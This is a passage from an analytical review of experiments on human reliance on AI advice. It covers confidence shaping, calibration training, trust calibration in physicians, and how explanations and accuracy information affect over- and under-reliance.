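*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 121 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read 20 short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), and the distance from zero measured their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction, labelled as either 51% or 80% accurate, and could move the slider.

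When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 23% of the time if their confidence had been above the median and 42% of the time if it had been lower. Even when the label showed 80%, confident people switched only 30% of the time. The next table shows the results for right and wrong advice separately.

| Share of disagreements in which people switched | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
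|---|---|---|
| AI right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| AI wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

Confidence was linked to how much advice people took, and much less to whether they took the right advice. Confident people rejected more good advice, as the theory predicts, but also more bad advice. Less confident people accepted bad advice about as often as good.

Takayanagi and colleagues write that adjusting people's self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative rise in how often people accepted right advice, from 27.9% to 41.2%, not a rise in accuracy. The experiment did not test how adjusting people's confidence affects their reliance on the AI. Lowering everyone's confidence would probably also make them accept more wrong advice, and the table suggests that this increase would be larger (22 points, against 13 for right advice). Since each switch to a wrong answer cancels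 out a switch to a right one, lower confidence would improve accuracy on these figures only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

The response scale may explain some of the link, because someone who starts at 90 has to move the slider much further to change sides than someone who starts at 10. People may also have been more confident about summaries that were easier to judge.

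The researchers did change people's confidence by varying the tone of the summaries. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading the positive or negative versions than the neutral one. They suggest that a system could reword text to raise or lower users' confidence. This might improve some decisions, but users would have no better reason for their new level of confidence than for their old one.

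### Teaching people to judge themselves

The tutorial in the logic experiment was meant to correct self-confidence more directly. People who got one of the four middle questions wrong saw the right answer, with a written explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. People without the tutorial answered the same questions without feedback.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the average would probably have fallen without a tutorial, because the comparison leaves out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and some of the 87 would have guessed correctly the second time by luck. He and colleagues did not compare the fall with the change among people who had no tutorial.

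The tutorial did not significantly affect overall accuracy on the second set (p = 0.12). The people who had misjudged themselves changed in opposite directions.

| Final answers right, tutorial group | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| People who underestimated their first score | 73% | 55% |
| People who overestimated their first score | 46% | 51% |

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given the underestimators an inflated opinion of themselves, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by exposing its mistakes. The second suggestion doesn't fit the underestimators' behaviour well, because they switched to the AI's answer about as often after the tutorial (48%) as before it (47%).

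Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since the underestimators were largely people who had just done unusually well. Their second score was close to the 57% average for all participants. The overestimators moved towards the same average from below, although their improvement could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups shrank from 27 points to 4, which suggests that much of the original gap was due to luck. The tutorial may have contributed, but only a comparison with similar people who didn't take it could show how much.

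*Are You Really Sure?* tested three other methods. In one experiment, 241 participants predicted from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000, without AI help. One group had to list reasons why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first made 20 extra predictions, learned the right answer after each, and saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

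| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing reasons against one's answer | Higher | Lower | More mental effort |
| Betting | Higher | No detectable change | Needs something to bet |
| Feedback | Higher | Lower | Takes longer and needs cases with known answers |

These comparisons are with a control group that used none of the methods. Its members had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who listed reasons or received feedback rated theirs. A bank would therefore learn little from asking its loan officers whether they are well calibrated.

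In the next experiment, 117 people made similar predictions with an AI that was right on 15 of 20 profiles and displayed its confidence. The 57 who had received feedback beforehand were better calibrated. Their final answers were also more accurate than those of the AI and of the people without feedback.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that calibrating people improves the team, because the feedback group may simply have become better at predicting income. They had practised on 20 extra profiles with the answers shown, while the others had seen only a few demonstration cases. Before seeing the AI's advice, the feedback group was already right about 78% of the profiles, compared with the AI's 75%, and the advice brought no significant further gain.

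Practice could also explain why feedback reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. In the paper, a wrong final answer counts as under-reliance whenever the AI was right, so the measure falls when people's own first answers improve. When people initially disagreed with the AI about a profile, feedback had no detectable effect on their final accuracy.

One result does suggest that feedback helped people use their self-knowledge better. When people who had received feedback disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. They made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, and more when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. Calibrating people therefore helps most when the AI is also well calibrated.

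Working with the AI may also undo the correction. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the self-confidence of 270 people drifted towards the AI's displayed confidence. If the loan officer came to feel 70% sure of every file because the AI displayed that level of confidence, she could no longer tell which ones to keep. The drift was smaller when people were told after each decision whether it was right, which suggests that feedback should continue after the initial training.

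A small experiment tried to correct doctors' trust in an AI without giving them feedback. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians at a Japanese university 20 written cases based on real patients. Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half the lists contained the right one. The physicians had three minutes to suggest up to three diagnoses. For each case, ten of them also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

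Those ten got 41.5% of the cases right, and the other ten got 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They correctly accepted 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but noticed the problem with only 36 of the 100 that didn't. Just asking them to assess the AI seems to have done little to make them sceptical.

The physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the list correctly, and 20.8% when they hadn't. A physician who has already worked out the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list, so this difference doesn't show that judging the AI well leads to better diagnoses.

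### When explanations make people follow the AI too often

An explanation might have made the faulty lists even more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In earlier studies the AI had usually been much better. In one on house prices, people working alone were wrong by $331,000 on average, the AI by $200,000, and people using the AI by $232,000. An explanation can look useful in such a study just by persuading people to follow the AI, even though the AI would do better on its own.

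Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the admission questions.

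On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, people with the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of that answer got 88%. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but the explanations never significantly improved their performance.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong. An explanation can therefore leave average accuracy unchanged while making people considerably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

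The researchers tried to prevent this by also giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the reviews, replacing the AI's highlights with ones a researcher chose made no significant difference either.

People seem to benefit more from knowing where an AI is weak. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people in the United States to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more and learned after each whether they were right. The AI was right on 80% of cases.

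| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, plus the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, plus the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, plus the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers produced the figures for similar people by training a second model to predict the AI's mistakes. This second model grouped cases by how reliable the AI was on them.

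People shown confidence scores and people shown figures for similar people both did significantly better than people with no AI. However, the researchers collected the data for the group without AI separately, so that comparison isn't randomized. People who learned about the AI's weak spots scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the prediction, but that difference could be due to chance.

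People who saw this information did not agree detectably more strongly with the statement "I am confident that I know how the AI makes its suggestions." Information can therefore help people use an AI without making them feel that they understand it. A fluent explanation may give them that feeling without helping them use the AI.

Even this kind of information can mislead. The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that the extra figures made four of them look doubtful and the other four look reliable. When a mistake looked doubtful, people who saw the figures for similar people had about half the odds of following it as people who saw only predictions. When it looked reliable, their odds were nearly double. Confidence scores had similar effects.

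### When people rely too little and when they rely too much

Whether the loan officer follows the AI depends on how accurate she thinks she is compared with the AI. Suppose she thinks she would get 65% of a certain kind of file right and the AI would get 70%, so she follows it. An explanation then raises her estimate of her own accuracy to 75%. If the explanation raises her estimate of the AI's accuracy only to 72%, she will start to overrule the AI. If it raises that estimate to 82%, she will follow the AI even more readily than before, although she is just as overconfident as in the first case.

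Overconfidence produces under-reliance when it makes a person prefer her own wrong answer to the AI's correct one. This is most likely when she has formed her own view of the case and doesn't think much better of the AI than of herself. If the AI is usually wrong when they disagree, her overconfidence may protect her from its mistakes.

Explanations lead to over-reliance when they make the AI's answers more convincing without making its mistakes easier to spot. This can happen even when people report more confidence in their own decisions. In the melanoma study, clinicians reported more confidence and also agreed with the AI more often.

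The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), which includes the logic experiment, similarly links under-reliance to misjudging one's own competence and over-reliance to misjudging the AI's. It also reports that explanations based on analogies, and systems that let users ask about the AI's reasoning in conversation, may create an illusion of explanatory depth that leads to over-reliance. If so, people who wrongly feel they understand an AI may follow it too readily, whereas if explanations inflated their self-confidence, we would expect them to overrule it.
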